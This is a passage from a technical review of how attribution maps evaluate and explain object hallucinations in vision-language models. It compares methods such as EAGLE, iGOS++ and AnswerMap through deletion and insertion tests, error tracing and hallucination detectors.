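| T-MM | 0.778 | 0.418 | 0.528 | 0.589 |
| IIA | 0.401 | 0.805 | 0.576 | 0.551 |
| iGOS++ | 0.366 | 0.811 | 0.305 | 0.778 |

iGOS++ was also best on the other three datasets and on Cambrian. On LLaVA-1.5, Grad-CAM and T-MM did much worse than a random order would. If both tests used the same blurred baseline, simply reversing T-MM's maps would give a deletion score of 0.418 and an insertion score of 0.778, close to those of iGOS++. T-MM's maps apparently contained useful information in the wrong direction. They may have been bright on background tokens such as attention sinks, or the method may not have been adapted correctly to this model. On LLaVA-OneVision, T-MM did slightly better than random, while IIA fell from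 nearly the best to slightly worse than random.

#### Captions and MMVP answers with EAGLE

Chen and colleagues scored whole captions from COCO and whole answers to MMVP questions. These are the gaps between insertion and deletion, calculated from their results:

| Model and dataset | LLaVA-CAM | iGOS++ | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | −0.002 | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMVP | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.049 |
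| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, COCO | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.241 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMVP | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.083 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, COCO | −0.012 | 0.055 | 0.302 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, MMVP | −0.011 | 0.012 | 0.123 |

EAGLE was clearly the best method. LLaVA-CAM consistently ranked regions about as well as a random order, and iGOS++ was only slightly better than random on LLaVA-1.5. The gaps between methods were smaller on MMVP, which Chen and colleagues attribute to those answers depending more on reasoning and language priors.

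#### Reasoned responses with VTRACE

Yuan and colleagues used six visual reasoning benchmarks, including MMStar, MathVista and MMMU. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote its reasoning and an answer to each question, and they kept this response fixed while they removed or restored image tokens. They scored the response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

score = exp((1 ÷ n) × Σ_t ln p_t)

where n is the number of generated tokens. VTRACE had the best insertion and deletion scores on every benchmark. The averages for VTRACE and three of its seven competitors are:

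| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 |
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 |

When image and text tokens were ranked together, VTRACE's deletion scores were on average 18.0 per cent lower than those of the best competitor on each benchmark. When only image tokens were ranked, the scores were on average 9.3 per cent lower.

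They also scored correct and incorrect answers separately. VTRACE's lead over the best competitor in image deletion fell from 0.044 for correct answers to 0.026 for incorrect ones, and its lead in insertion fell from 0.054 to 0.033. That it still led on incorrect answers is encouraging for the study of errors. But the score covers every word of the response, so a map could score well by showing the regions behind the reasoning in general and still miss the region behind one false claim.

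#### AnswerMap's two tests

*AnswerMap* uses an agreement test and a deletion test. In the agreement test, Qwen3-VL-4B points to an object described in RefCOCOg. The score, AUC, is the probability that the map ranks the cell at that point above a random cell, so chance is 0.5. In the deletion test, the researchers hide the highest-scoring eighth of the image and repeat a GQA question that the model had answered correctly. GQA questions are about objects and their relations.

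| Method | Agreement (AUC) | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, K = 8 | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| T-MM | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random map or region | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

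Combining grids of 3 and 5 bands raised AnswerMap's agreement to 0.853, so the main comparison in the paper is 0.85 for AnswerMap against 0.38 for attention. The 0.38 comes from the attention layer labelled "best", but the last layer reached 0.464, so the comparison understates attention's agreement. The "best" layer was probably chosen by the correlation between the map's average position and the model's point, which was 0.22 for that layer and −0.04 for the last one.

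The agreement test also measures something narrower than faithfulness. A VLM can correctly locate the surfboard when asked and still have answered an earlier question from its language prior. The test also favors AnswerMap, because AnswerMap's questions about the strips also concern the described object's location. The deletion test gives better evidence of what the VLM used to answer.

AnswerMap's lead over occlusion in that test is uncertain. With 400 answers, a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The lead was 4.6 points on Qwen3-VL-4B, but only 0.4 to 0.8 points, or at most about three answers, on three other models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The results better support using AnswerMap instead of occlusion to save computation than to get more faithful maps.

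### Why rankings do not transfer

For iGOS++ on LLaVA-1.5 and MMVP, two studies report very different results:

| | Xing and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.366 | 0.770 |
| Insertion | 0.811 | 0.772 |
| Tokens | Those that depend on the image, never the first | All tokens of the answer |
| Scale | Full image is 1, baseline is 0 | Apparently plain probabilities |
| Questions | 35% of MMVP, without answer choices | No such selection reported |

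All three differences shift the results in the observed direction. Words such as "is" and "the" stay likely whichever part of the image one hides, which brings the insertion and deletion areas close to the answer's average probability. Plain probabilities also make differences look smaller than normalized ones do. For example, if an answer has a probability of 0.80 with the image and 0.74 without it, areas of 0.78 for insertion and 0.76 for deletion become 0.67 and 0.33 after normalization. Including questions that the model can answer without the image also narrows the gap between the two areas.

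But these differences probably don't explain the whole conflict. Chen and colleagues also scored only the tokens that changed by more than 0.2 when they masked the whole image. On those tokens, iGOS++ had an insertion score of 0.583 and a deletion score of 0.578, a gap of about 0.004. If masking lowers each token's probability by at least 0.2, normalization can raise that gap to at most 0.02, far below the 0.445 that Xing and colleagues found. EAGLE's gap on the same tokens was 0.184, so the tokens did depend on the image.

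The rest may come from how each team ran iGOS++. Chen and colleagues say it is sensitive to its parameters, and the settings that suit one target or baseline image may not suit another. Running both versions on the same questions with the same target would help test this. Until then, neither pair of numbers is a general measure of how faithful iGOS++ is on LLaVA-1.5.

The model also matters. In *AnswerMap*'s agreement test, attention did worse than chance on Qwen3-VL-4B but was the strongest competitor on Qwen3-VL-8B, with an AUC of 0.634. Attention rollout was close to random in the same paper's deletion test, but Yuan and colleagues found a clear gap of 0.17 between rollout's insertion and deletion scores. They used the larger model, removed image tokens instead of pixels, and explained long responses instead of short answers. Any of these differences could have affected the result.

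The choice of score can change how two methods compare, even within one experiment. On RefCOCOg, AnswerMap with combined grids had a much higher AUC than T-MM (0.853 against 0.656). When *AnswerMap* compared the map's average position with the model's point, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.711 and 0.706. The average position of T-MM's maps shifted with the model's point from image to image, but the maps were often not bright at the point itself.

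### Methods that optimize the score

EAGLE's search aims for almost exactly the quantities that deletion and insertion measure. For a single token and N regions, adding up the search objective F (insight plus necessity) along the whole order gives

Σ_r F(first r regions) ≈ N × (1 + insertion area − deletion area)

EAGLE therefore searches for the order with the largest possible gap. iGOS++ also optimizes for both effects, but less directly, because its objective includes penalties on the mask. LLaVA-CAM and TAM do not optimize either score. Occlusion has a similar advantage in *AnswerMap*'s deletion test, because it makes its maps by covering one cell at a time with grey, on the same 8 by 8 grid that the test uses.

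A high score is still informative, because hiding regions in EAGLE's order does lower the probability quickly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method indicates how well attribution could do. But the search may also have found regions whose removal confuses the model in that particular test. A stricter test would evaluate with a different fill and region shape from those used in the search, for instance by searching with grey superpixels and evaluating with blurred squares.

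### Images unlike those in training

Few training photographs contain large grey blocks, so covering part of an image with one may change a model's answer simply because the picture looks strange. *AnswerMap* measures such side effects using correct answers that stayed correct when the whole image was removed. Hiding only the map's highest-scoring region changed 22.0 per cent of those answers in Qwen3-VL-4B and 31.1 per cent in Qwen3-VL-8B. Hiding a random region changed just over 2 per cent.

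The model gave these answers without any image, so the hidden region cannot have been necessary for them. The rest of the picture may have misled the model when the region was hidden. For example, a model might guess that a café sign says "COFFEE" without seeing the image, but read "FEE" when a grey block covers the first half of the word. A random-region control does not detect this effect, because random regions rarely cut through the relevant word.

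This is a good reason to use more than one fill and to look at the shape of the curve as well as its area. The picture is almost empty by the last steps of deletion, so a drop while the first tenth or fifth of the image is being deleted is easier to interpret than one near the end. Recording the new answer also helps. If hiding the surfboard changes "Yes" to "No", the surfboard probably supported the snowboard claim. If the model instead starts to describe a grey rectangle, we learn little about the surfboard's role.

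### Tests on chest X-rays

Medical images allow a closer comparison between what experts consider relevant and what a model uses. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) put heatmaps from medical VLMs through three tests:

1. It compared a map's overlap with the marked area against its overlap with boxes that were shifted, far away or of random size. If the overlap is just as high with a shifted box, the map has found only the general part of the chest.
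2. It checked how well the maps matched radiologists' outlines, including whether the highest point lay inside.
3. It hid each cell of a 16 by 16 grid, which takes 256 runs per image, to find out whether the bright cells affected the answer.

Every VLM in the study failed at least one test. The classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, so passing is possible. But when a VLM's map misses the marked area, the mapping method may have failed, or the map may correctly show that the VLM did not use that area.

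*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem with the benchmark MedGround-Bench. The benchmark combines three collections of X-rays in which experts marked the location of findings, and turns each finding into the question "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?" An image-editing model then changes the marked region. The benchmark keeps the example only if this edit shows that the region determines the VLM's answer, so a map that misses the region has missed something the model used.

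However, this selection removes answers that come from the language prior or from an unexpected part of the image, such as the printed characters that misled the COVID-19 classifier described earlier. A method that always highlights what a radiologist would mark could score well on this benchmark and still fail on those cases.

### A minimum test protocol

For a single map, such as one for the false "Yes" in the surfboard photograph, the following tests cover the main ways in which a map can mislead:

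1. **Fix the target.** Keep the question, the earlier words of the answer and the target tokens the same throughout. Record the target's probability with the full image and with two baselines, such as grey and blur.
2. **Hide the top region.** Hide the highest-scoring eighth of the image and compare the change with those from 20 random regions of the same size and similar shape. Check its direction as well as its size, and repeat with the second fill.
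3. **Draw the curves.** Run deletion and insertion in eight steps with both fills. Include a random order and one that starts at the centre of the image. Report the plain probabilities next to any normalized areas.
4. **Remake the map.** Use a blank image, a different photograph and the name of an absent object that the model does not report. Compare the scores before rescaling. For a new combination of method and model, also randomize the weights.
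5. **Report localization separately.** Use it only for objects that are in the image, and include the score for always choosing the centre.

The first three steps take about 130 runs of the model. *AnswerMap* reports 65 runs in 1.80 seconds for occlusion on Qwen3-VL-4B, and at that speed the three steps take less than four seconds per image. Remaking the map takes longer for slow methods such as EAGLE.

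A researcher comparing mapping methods also needs to use the same target tokens, images and fills for all of them. At least one test should use a fill and region shape that none of the methods optimized for, and the results should include the uncertainty across images.

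## Finding the image regions behind a hallucinated object

When a researcher already knows that an answer is wrong, a map can suggest which part of the image led to it. Hiding that part tests whether the error depends on it. The result can point to a cause, such as a look-alike object or the language prior, although several causes may act together.

### Tracing a known error

The false "Yes" about the snowboard can be traced in six steps:

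1. Check the photograph itself as well as its label. If there is a snowboard in it after all, there is no hallucination to explain.
2. Take the difference between the two logits, z_yes − z_no, as the target and keep the question fixed.
3. Make a map.
4. Hide the regions that most favour "Yes", one after another, until the answer becomes "No". Record how much of the image this takes.
5. Hide random regions of the same size.
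6. Compare the results with the patterns in the table below.

Suppose the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits is 2.2, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90. Hiding the surfboard lowers the difference by 3.05 to −0.85, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30. If hiding any of 20 random regions lowers the difference by at most 0.6, the surfboard probably matters. If hiding many of them lowers it by about 3, the answer was fragile and the surfboard has no special role.

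| Likely cause | Effect of hiding regions | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike object | Hiding the look-alike removes the false "Yes" | The model gives the look-alike the wrong name when shown it alone |
| Inference from the scene | Hiding another object or the background removes the false "Yes" | The model names that object or background correctly |
| Language prior | Hiding any region changes little | "Yes" stays likely with unrelated photographs |
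| Missed object | Hiding a distracting region turns a false "No" into "Yes" | An enlarged crop of the object gives "Yes" |
| Right information, wrong answer | Hiding the relevant region changes the target, but the full image still gives the wrong answer | The correct word can be read from the model's hidden states |
| Wrong label | Hiding a real object removes the "Yes" | A person finds the object in the photograph |

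An error can fit more than one row. Zhang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to split the log-odds of an answer into two parts:

ln [P(yes | image, question) ÷ P(no | image, question)] = ln [P(image | yes, question) ÷ P(image | no, question)] + ln [P(yes | question) ÷ P(no | question)]

The first term on the right is the evidence from the image, and the second is the language prior. Suppose the prior contributes 1.0, the surfboard 1.5 and the rest of the beach −2.0. The total is 0.5, so the model answers "Yes". Without the surfboard the total is −1.0, and without the prior it is −0.5. Removing either one corrects the answer, so it makes little sense to call only one of them the real cause. In an actual VLM, the contributions may not simply add up, because the effect of one region can depend on the others.

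### Correcting RePOPE errors with EAGLE

Chen and colleagues applied EAGLE to RePOPE questions that four models had answered wrongly. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No" first and could then add a short explanation. EAGLE ranked the image regions by how much they supported the correct answer. The misleading regions therefore come last, so anyone repeating the test has to hide regions starting from the end of the ranking.

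Both measures of success use the model's actual answer after each removal. The first is the average share of regions that had to be removed before the answer became correct. The second is the share of errors corrected by removing at most 10 per cent of the regions. With 64 regions, this limit allows six removals. An error corrected after five removals has a minimal correction region of 7.8 per cent and counts as a success.

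The results below compare EAGLE with the best of three other methods (LLaVA-CAM, iGOS++ and TAM) on each measure:

| Model | Corrected within 10%: EAGLE | Best other method | Average share removed: EAGLE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.5% | 37.5% | 8.4% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.4% | 42.2% | 8.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% | 35.4% | 14.4% | 53.6% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 80.0% | 38.8% | 6.8% | 40.8% |

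EAGLE's lead is too large to be due to chance, even though the samples seem to be small. On LLaVA-1.5, the success rates of EAGLE, iGOS++ and TAM are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests that each was tested on about 80 errors. EAGLE's rate of 77.5 per cent would then have a standard error of about five percentage points. LLaVA-CAM's rate of 19.7 per cent is not a multiple of 1/80, so the methods may not all have been tested on the same set of errors.

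The deletion score helps show whether the misleading regions are sufficient to produce the error. As Chen and colleagues removed the regions that supported the correct answer on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability of that answer averaged only 0.03. When the error is a false "Yes", this means the model kept reporting the object with only the misleading regions left, almost until the image was empty. When the model has missed a real object, a low score is less surprising, because the test hides the object early.

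The results combine missed objects with false claims that an object is present. *Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports POPE results for the same Qwen model, which confirmed 77.8 per cent of the objects that were present. Between 94.0 and 98.7 per cent of its "Yes" answers were right, depending on the question set. That means about 333 missed objects and 130 false claims across the three sets. Some of the misses count as correct answers under RePOPE's labels, but missed objects could still make up much of EAGLE's sample, so its success rates cannot be read as rates for hallucinated objects alone.

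#### What the examples show

For the snowboard question, hiding a small part of the photograph changes LLaVA-1.5's answer from "Yes" to "No". The map highlights the surfboard, which supports the idea that the model mistook the surfboard for a snowboard. In an InternVL3.5 example, the question is about a spoon, and Chen and colleagues trace the error to a fork that partly hides it. Covering the fork cannot reveal the hidden part of the spoon, so if the answer improves, it is presumably because the fork no longer competes with the visible part.

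Qwen2.5-VL gives longer explanations, which make some of the changes easier to interpret. In one photograph, it reports a nonexistent phone on a desk next to some headphones, and Chen and colleagues trace this error to a reflective area that looks like a phone screen. After that area is removed, the model lists a monitor, a laptop, a keyboard and a mouse, but no phone. In another photograph, it misses a person on a couch. When the distracting regions are hidden, it describes someone partly concealed by the back of the couch.

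In other examples, the model seems to respond to the editing itself. In one, it first misses a truck behind some sheep. Its corrected answer mentions the truck, but also "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo". The black fill may have led the model to assume that something large was behind it. In another, the model no longer mentions a hallucinated bicycle, but its new explanation refers to segments of a larger image, which suggests that it was describing a picture with pieces missing.

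Chen and colleagues link LLaVA-1.5's errors to visually similar structures, Qwen2.5-VL's to small or partly hidden objects, and InternVL3.5's to overlapping objects. They base these links on a few selected pictures for each model and did not count how many errors had each cause, although their correction rates do come from counts.

### When a correction does not reveal the cause

Chen and colleagues do not compare their results with random removals, so some of the corrections may come from disturbing the image. The other three methods offer a rough substitute. In 8 of the 12 combinations of these methods and models, insertion scored lower than deletion, which means that they ordered the regions worse than random. These methods still corrected between 19 and 42 per cent of the errors within the 10 per cent limit, so random removal might do about as well.

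EAGLE's search also tries many altered images, so one may produce the correct answer by chance. A fair control would give random removal the same number of attempts and keep the best result. Another would run the same search on correct "Yes" answers and measure how often it can turn them into "No" by hiding a tenth of the regions.

Experiments by Xu and colleagues show why such controls matter. They used 100 steps of optimization to find small changes to an image that made a VLM give the wrong answer. Each colour value could change by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale. The changes produced hallucinations even though they were spread over the image and added no visible look-alike object. A change that reverses an answer can therefore be very different from whatever caused the answer in an ordinary photograph.

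Blocking the surfboard is less artificial than adding optimized noise, because a person can recognise what was removed. The result would be more convincing if it also held when the surfboard was covered with a different fill or edited out of the photograph.

### Hallucinated and correct "Yes" answers on POPE

AnswerMap provides a more independent test, since it makes its map from separate strips without searching for a removal that changes the answer. *AnswerMap* reports that Qwen3-VL-4B answered "Yes" 4,006 times on POPE and that 223 of these answers were hallucinations according to the labels. Hiding the highest-scoring eighth of the image, or a random eighth, changed the following shares:

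| Type of "Yes" answer | Map region hidden | Random region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 41.0% | 1.4% |
| Object absent | 69.5% | 11.2% |

If the test included all 223 hallucinations, hiding the map's region corrected 155 of them and hiding a random region corrected 25, so for at least 130 the correction depended on which region was hidden. This is good evidence that many of the model's false claims rely on a limited part of the image, but it comes from only one 4-billion-parameter model.

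The last column also shows that a random removal changed hallucinated answers eight times as often as correct ones. This would happen if the model were usually less certain when it hallucinated. Suppose z_yes − z_no is 6 for a real dog and 0.2 for a false snowboard. If covering any eighth of the image lowers the difference by 0.3, the model still answers yes for the dog but switches to no for the snowboard.

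For the same reason, the higher rate of 69.5 per cent does not mean that the highlighted regions had a larger effect on hallucinations. Hiding the dog might lower the logit difference for "dog" from 6 to 1, while hiding the surfboard lowers the logit difference for "snowboard" from 0.8 to −0.2. Only the answer about the snowboard changes, even though the drop for the dog is five times as large. Reporting the average drop in the logit difference would avoid this problem, as would comparing hallucinated and correct answers that start with about the same difference.

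Removing any part of a picture may also make "No" more likely, because less of the scene is left. Random removals measure only part of this effect, because a random region is often plain background, whereas the map's region usually contains an object. A better control would hide another object of similar size and repeat the question. *AnswerMap* does not report how often the same removals turn a "No" into a "Yes", which would also be useful to know.

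#### Labels and the claim of no anchor

Some of the 223 hallucinations are probably correct answers. The RePOPE annotators found wrong "no" labels on about 76 of the 4,500 questions about supposedly absent objects. If Qwen3-VL-4B recognised most of these objects, up to a third of its "hallucinations" were correct. Hiding a real but unlabelled person, for example, should remove the "Yes". Labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain the rate of 69.5 per cent, because hiding the map's region changed only 41 per cent of the answers about objects with correct labels. Even so, the test should be repeated with RePOPE's labels.

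The deletion results also fit poorly with the claim in *AnswerMap* that a hallucinated object is "anchored nowhere", because the region with the highest scores influenced the answer for most of the hallucinations in this test. *AnswerMap* bases its claim on the maximum of the map, which tends to be lower when the object is absent. But a map with a low maximum can still show a clear location. For example, if the surfboard's strips give "Yes" with a probability of 0.6 and the other strips give 0.1, the map has a modest peak in the right place.

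### Look-alike objects and neglected regions

Xu and colleagues argue that many hallucinations come from faulty visual information rather than the language prior. Using maps from a smoothed version of Grad-CAM, they describe two kinds of error in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model may focus on something that looks like the object in question and report an object that is absent, or it may focus on an irrelevant region and miss one that is present. They base each description on one selected photograph.

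They also measured how concentrated the maps were for 500 hallucinated and 500 correct samples, using the normalized Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ_i m_i × ln m_i ÷ ln N

Here m_i is the share of the map's total score at position i, and N is the number of positions. H is 1 if the map is spread evenly over the whole image and 0 if one position has the entire score. H was 6.2 per cent lower for absent objects when the model hallucinated them, and 5.1 per cent higher for present objects when the model missed them. These differences are modest. For a map spread evenly over 144 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 positions, a 6.2 per cent fall in H is equivalent to shrinking the map to about 106 positions.

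Xu and colleagues interpret this as an inverted pattern in which the model concentrates when it should not and fails to concentrate when it should. But a simpler explanation fits all four groups:

| Object | Answer | Correct? | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | Yes | More concentrated |
| Present | No | No | More spread out |
| Absent | No | Yes | More spread out |
| Absent | Yes | No | More concentrated |

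In each pair, the "Yes" answer has the more concentrated map, whether it is right or wrong, so maps for "Yes" may just look different from maps for "No". Linking concentration to hallucination would require comparing false "Yes" answers with correct "Yes" answers. The type of map is also a weakness, because LLaVA-CAM, which also uses smoothed Grad-CAM, ranked regions about as well as a random order in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

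Their experiments on the vision encoder do not depend on maps. They changed what LLaVA-1.5 received and measured its average accuracy on POPE:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noise added to the image | 73.9% |
| Image reduced to 112 by 112 pixels | 75.1% |
| Weaker encoder | 82.2% |
| No change | 84.2% |
| Stronger encoder | 86.4% |

Better visual information evidently leads to fewer errors. The experiment does not show how many of the original errors came from look-alikes, because noise and low resolution can also hide real objects, and accuracy counts both false detections and missed objects. It also does not rule out the language prior as a cause, since a model may rely more on what usually appears in such a sentence when the board is unclear.

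Xu and colleagues asked the model ten object questions about each image and called the image hallucinated if the model got any of them wrong. They then measured the cosine similarity between the image's representation and that of a correct caption. The similarity averaged 0.158 for images with no wrong answers and −0.122 for hallucinated ones, which suggests that the model represents the hallucinated images less well. However, crowded or unusual photographs could both lower the similarity and lead to more mistakes, and one score for a whole image cannot identify the region that caused a particular error.

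### The right region and the wrong answer

A model may use the relevant region and still give the wrong answer, in which case the map looks just like one for a correct answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* and Veikherman and colleagues found that models often have the right evidence when they answer wrongly. A hallucinated object has no correct region to find, but the image can contain evidence that the model should count against the object, such as the surfboard's fin.

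Zhang and colleagues examined how this happens for attributes. They read out the yes-minus-no difference at successive layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For materials such as rubber, paper and leather, the ratio of its average size to its variation between images fell from about 35 near layer 17 to below 0.9 in layer 36, the last layer. They conclude that the model loses a useful visual signal in the final layers.

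The ratio alone cannot establish this, because it is also high when the readout is almost the same for every image, as it might be in a middle layer, where the answer may not yet be determined. A classifier trained on the hidden states of layer 28 gives better evidence. It lowered the rate of false "Yes" answers about materials by 10.8 percentage points, but raised the share of real materials missed by 5.6 points. Some information that could have prevented the errors was therefore available before the last layers.

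They also report that a similar ratio in the final layer correlates at −0.916 with the rate of false "Yes" answers across 46 material words. Most of this correlation follows from the definitions. If a word's differences have a bell-shaped distribution with a negative mean, about 16 per cent of them lie above zero and produce a false "Yes" when the ratio is 1, and about 31 per cent do when it is 0.5.

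Wrong labels affected this analysis too. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave 20 "Yes" answers about steel that were counted as false, but in 18 of these cases the object looked metallic. If those 18 are not counted as errors, the error rate for "steel" falls from 45.5 to 4.5 per cent.

These findings concern attributes of real objects and may not apply to the hallucinated snowboard, but they suggest also checking what the image tokens on the surfboard decode to. If they decode to "surfboard" but the model still answers "Yes" about a snowboard, the error probably arises after the model has correctly identified the board.

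### Errors from the language prior

In captions, the language prior may become stronger as the text gets longer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, measured this with the log-likelihood ratio described earlier, but set the image's features to zero instead of using a baseline image. In LLaVA-1.5, the average log-likelihood ratio fell from 0.39 in the first half of the text to 0.07 in the second, which means the image made a token about 1.5 times as likely in the first half and about 1.07 times as likely in the second. In Shikra, another 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 1.13 to 0.41. This fits the earlier finding that hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption.

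But a low ratio is weak evidence that a particular word is hallucinated. On 50 COCO images, the ratio separated hallucinated from other tokens with an AUROC of 0.588, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the tenth of tokens with the lowest ratios, only 1.6 per cent were hallucinated, compared with 0.43 per cent in the second-highest tenth. Zhao and colleagues report that the ratio does better than the entropy of the model's predictions, which had an AUROC of 0.380, but reversing the entropy score would give 0.620, which is higher than the ratio's 0.588. They describe the ratio as a diagnostic heuristic and do not claim that it identifies causes.

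For attributes, Zhang and colleagues found that the prior played a mixed role. The model's preference for "Yes" with a grey image correlated with the error rate at 0.42 across colour words but only 0.03 across material words. They also found no hallucinations in 278 cases where the model favoured "Yes" with the grey image and "No" with the real one, but they had selected only cases in which the model correctly answered "No", so none was possible.

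#### What the map looks like

If a false "Yes" comes entirely from the prior, an occlusion map should have scores close to zero everywhere before rescaling, with no region standing out from random ones. EAGLE's probability curve should also be nearly flat.

Maps from attention, the logit lens or AnswerMap may have bright regions even when the prior causes the hallucination, for the reasons given earlier, so identifying the prior as the cause also requires a removal test.

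#### Why an empty map is not enough

An occlusion map can also be empty when the evidence in the image is redundant or spread thinly over the whole scene.

A real effect can also be hard to see when the model is very confident. If z_yes − z_no falls from 9 to 6, the probability of "Yes" only drops from 0.9999 to 0.9975, so a map of probability changes looks empty even though a map of logit changes shows the effect.

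To test the prior directly, a researcher can ask the model the same question about several unrelated photographs, such as ones of a kitchen, a street and a forest. If the model still reports a snowboard in most of them, the text is probably enough to produce the answer. A blank image is less reliable, as explained earlier. The researcher can also ask the model about ten other objects that are absent from the original photograph. If it answers "Yes" for nearly all of them, the error reflects a general bias toward answering "Yes".

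The earlier words in a caption complicate this test. In "a man in a thick suit carrying a snowboard", the text before "snowboard" may be enough to make that word likely whatever the photograph shows, but the model wrote "thick suit" because of the image. A separate map for "thick suit" would show which image regions led to that phrase and so indirectly influenced "snowboard".

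## Flagging hallucinated objects without the right answer at hand

Tracing an error starts from an answer already known to be wrong. In ordinary use, nobody has checked the answer against the photograph, and a claim that it shows a snowboard reads the same whether it is true or false. A detector has to score each such claim to separate hallucinated claims from grounded ones, which are about objects that are in the image. Researchers usually judge a detector by its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen grounded one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

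### The highest value of an AnswerMap

AnswerMap's strips provide a simple score of this kind. Each cell of the map is a row's probability times a column's, so the brightest cell is always

maximum = highest row probability × highest column probability

A low maximum counts as a sign of hallucination. For example, the maximum is 0.90 if the best row and the best column both give 0.95 for a real dog, but 0.36 if both give 0.6 for a hallucinated snowboard. A researcher can compute this maximum from the usual 16 runs, before the model has answered the original question.

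*AnswerMap* reports that Qwen3-VL-4B answered "Yes" to 4,006 POPE questions and that 223 of those answers were hallucinations. The maximum separated the hallucinations from the other answers with an AUC of 0.833, without training on labelled answers. POPE's label errors affect both groups, so some of the supposedly grounded answers are probably hallucinations too.

*AnswerMap* does not report how well the model's own probability of "Yes" for the full photograph separates hallucinated answers from grounded ones. This probability requires no extra runs, and it may well be lower for hallucinated answers, since hiding a random region changed them eight times as often as grounded ones. It is therefore unclear how much the method's 16 extra runs add.

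The score will also miss some hallucinations, because it comes from the same model that made the claim. If the model assigns "snowboard" a probability of 0.95 for the strip with the surfboard, the false claim passes as grounded. A general bias towards answering "Yes" also raises the maximum, though comparing the highest strip with the lowest might reveal it. False alarms are likely for large objects that no single strip shows well enough to recognise.

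A low maximum also doesn't mean that the answer came from the text. When *AnswerMap* used the maximum to predict whether a correct answer had needed the image, the AUC was 0.49, which is about chance.

### What an AUC of 0.833 means in use

The AUC does not depend on how common hallucinations are, but the usefulness of a flag does. Suppose the threshold catches 75 per cent of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 25 per cent of the grounded claims. These rates are an assumption, though they fit an AUC of 0.833 if the scores of both groups have bell-shaped distributions of the same width. Applied to the 4,006 answers, they give:

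| | Hallucinated | Grounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 167 | 946 | 1,113 |
| Not flagged | 56 | 2,837 | 2,893 |
| Total | 223 | 3,783 | 4,006 |

Only 15 per cent of the flags are right, because there are 17 grounded claims for every hallucinated one. A person who checked only the flagged answers, 28 per cent of the answers, would still find three quarters of the hallucinations. But a program that changed every flagged "Yes" to "No" would correct 167 answers and make 946 correct ones wrong.

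A stricter threshold makes the flags more reliable but misses more hallucinations. Under the same assumption of bell-shaped distributions, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of the grounded claims catches about 17 per cent of the hallucinations. It flags about 38 claims of each kind, so about half the flags are correct.

The share of flags that are right also depends on the mix of questions. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects. If the model kept the same error rates, then at the 75 and 25 per cent rates about 2 per cent of the flags would be right if one in ten questions were about absent objects, and 61 per cent if nine in ten were. Precision measured on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision where the mix is different.

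### Confidence decoded from the image tokens

A cheaper score comes from the logit lens, which reads words from the hidden states of the image tokens. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, define the internal confidence of an object o as

c_o = highest probability of o at any image token in any layer

For LLaVA-1.5, this is the highest of 576 × 32 = 18,432 probabilities. The researchers use the most probable token if the object's name has several.

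In one of their examples, LLaVA describes a church with a clock tower and mentions two people and a parked car. The internal confidence is 98.0 per cent for the clock, 7.2 for the car and 2.1 for a person. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold for LLaVA at 10 per cent, so the detector flags both the car and the people as hallucinated. The word "person" is difficult for this method because, they suspect, image tokens on people score higher for more specific words such as "skier" or "girl", so a person who really is in the picture can get a low score.

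They compared internal confidence with the probability the model gave the object's word when it wrote the caption. The AUCs were:

| Model | Internal confidence | Probability of the word |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Cambrian-1-8B | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The first two rows come from 5,000 COCO images and the last two from 500. Internal confidence was better on all four models, but the thresholds ranged from 10 to 40 per cent, so anyone applying the method to a new model needs some labelled examples to choose a threshold.

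The method is also weak on look-alikes, because a single image token that decodes strongly to "snowboard" is enough to make the false claim look grounded. It is better suited to hallucinated objects that the image tokens decode to only weakly, if at all.

#### Editing the object out

Jiang and colleagues also use the flags to change the caption. Their algorithm, ProjectAway, takes a vector t for the object's name from the model's own hidden states and subtracts its direction from every image token k that points partly the same way:

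k′ = k − α × (k · t ÷ |t|²) × t, if k · t > 0

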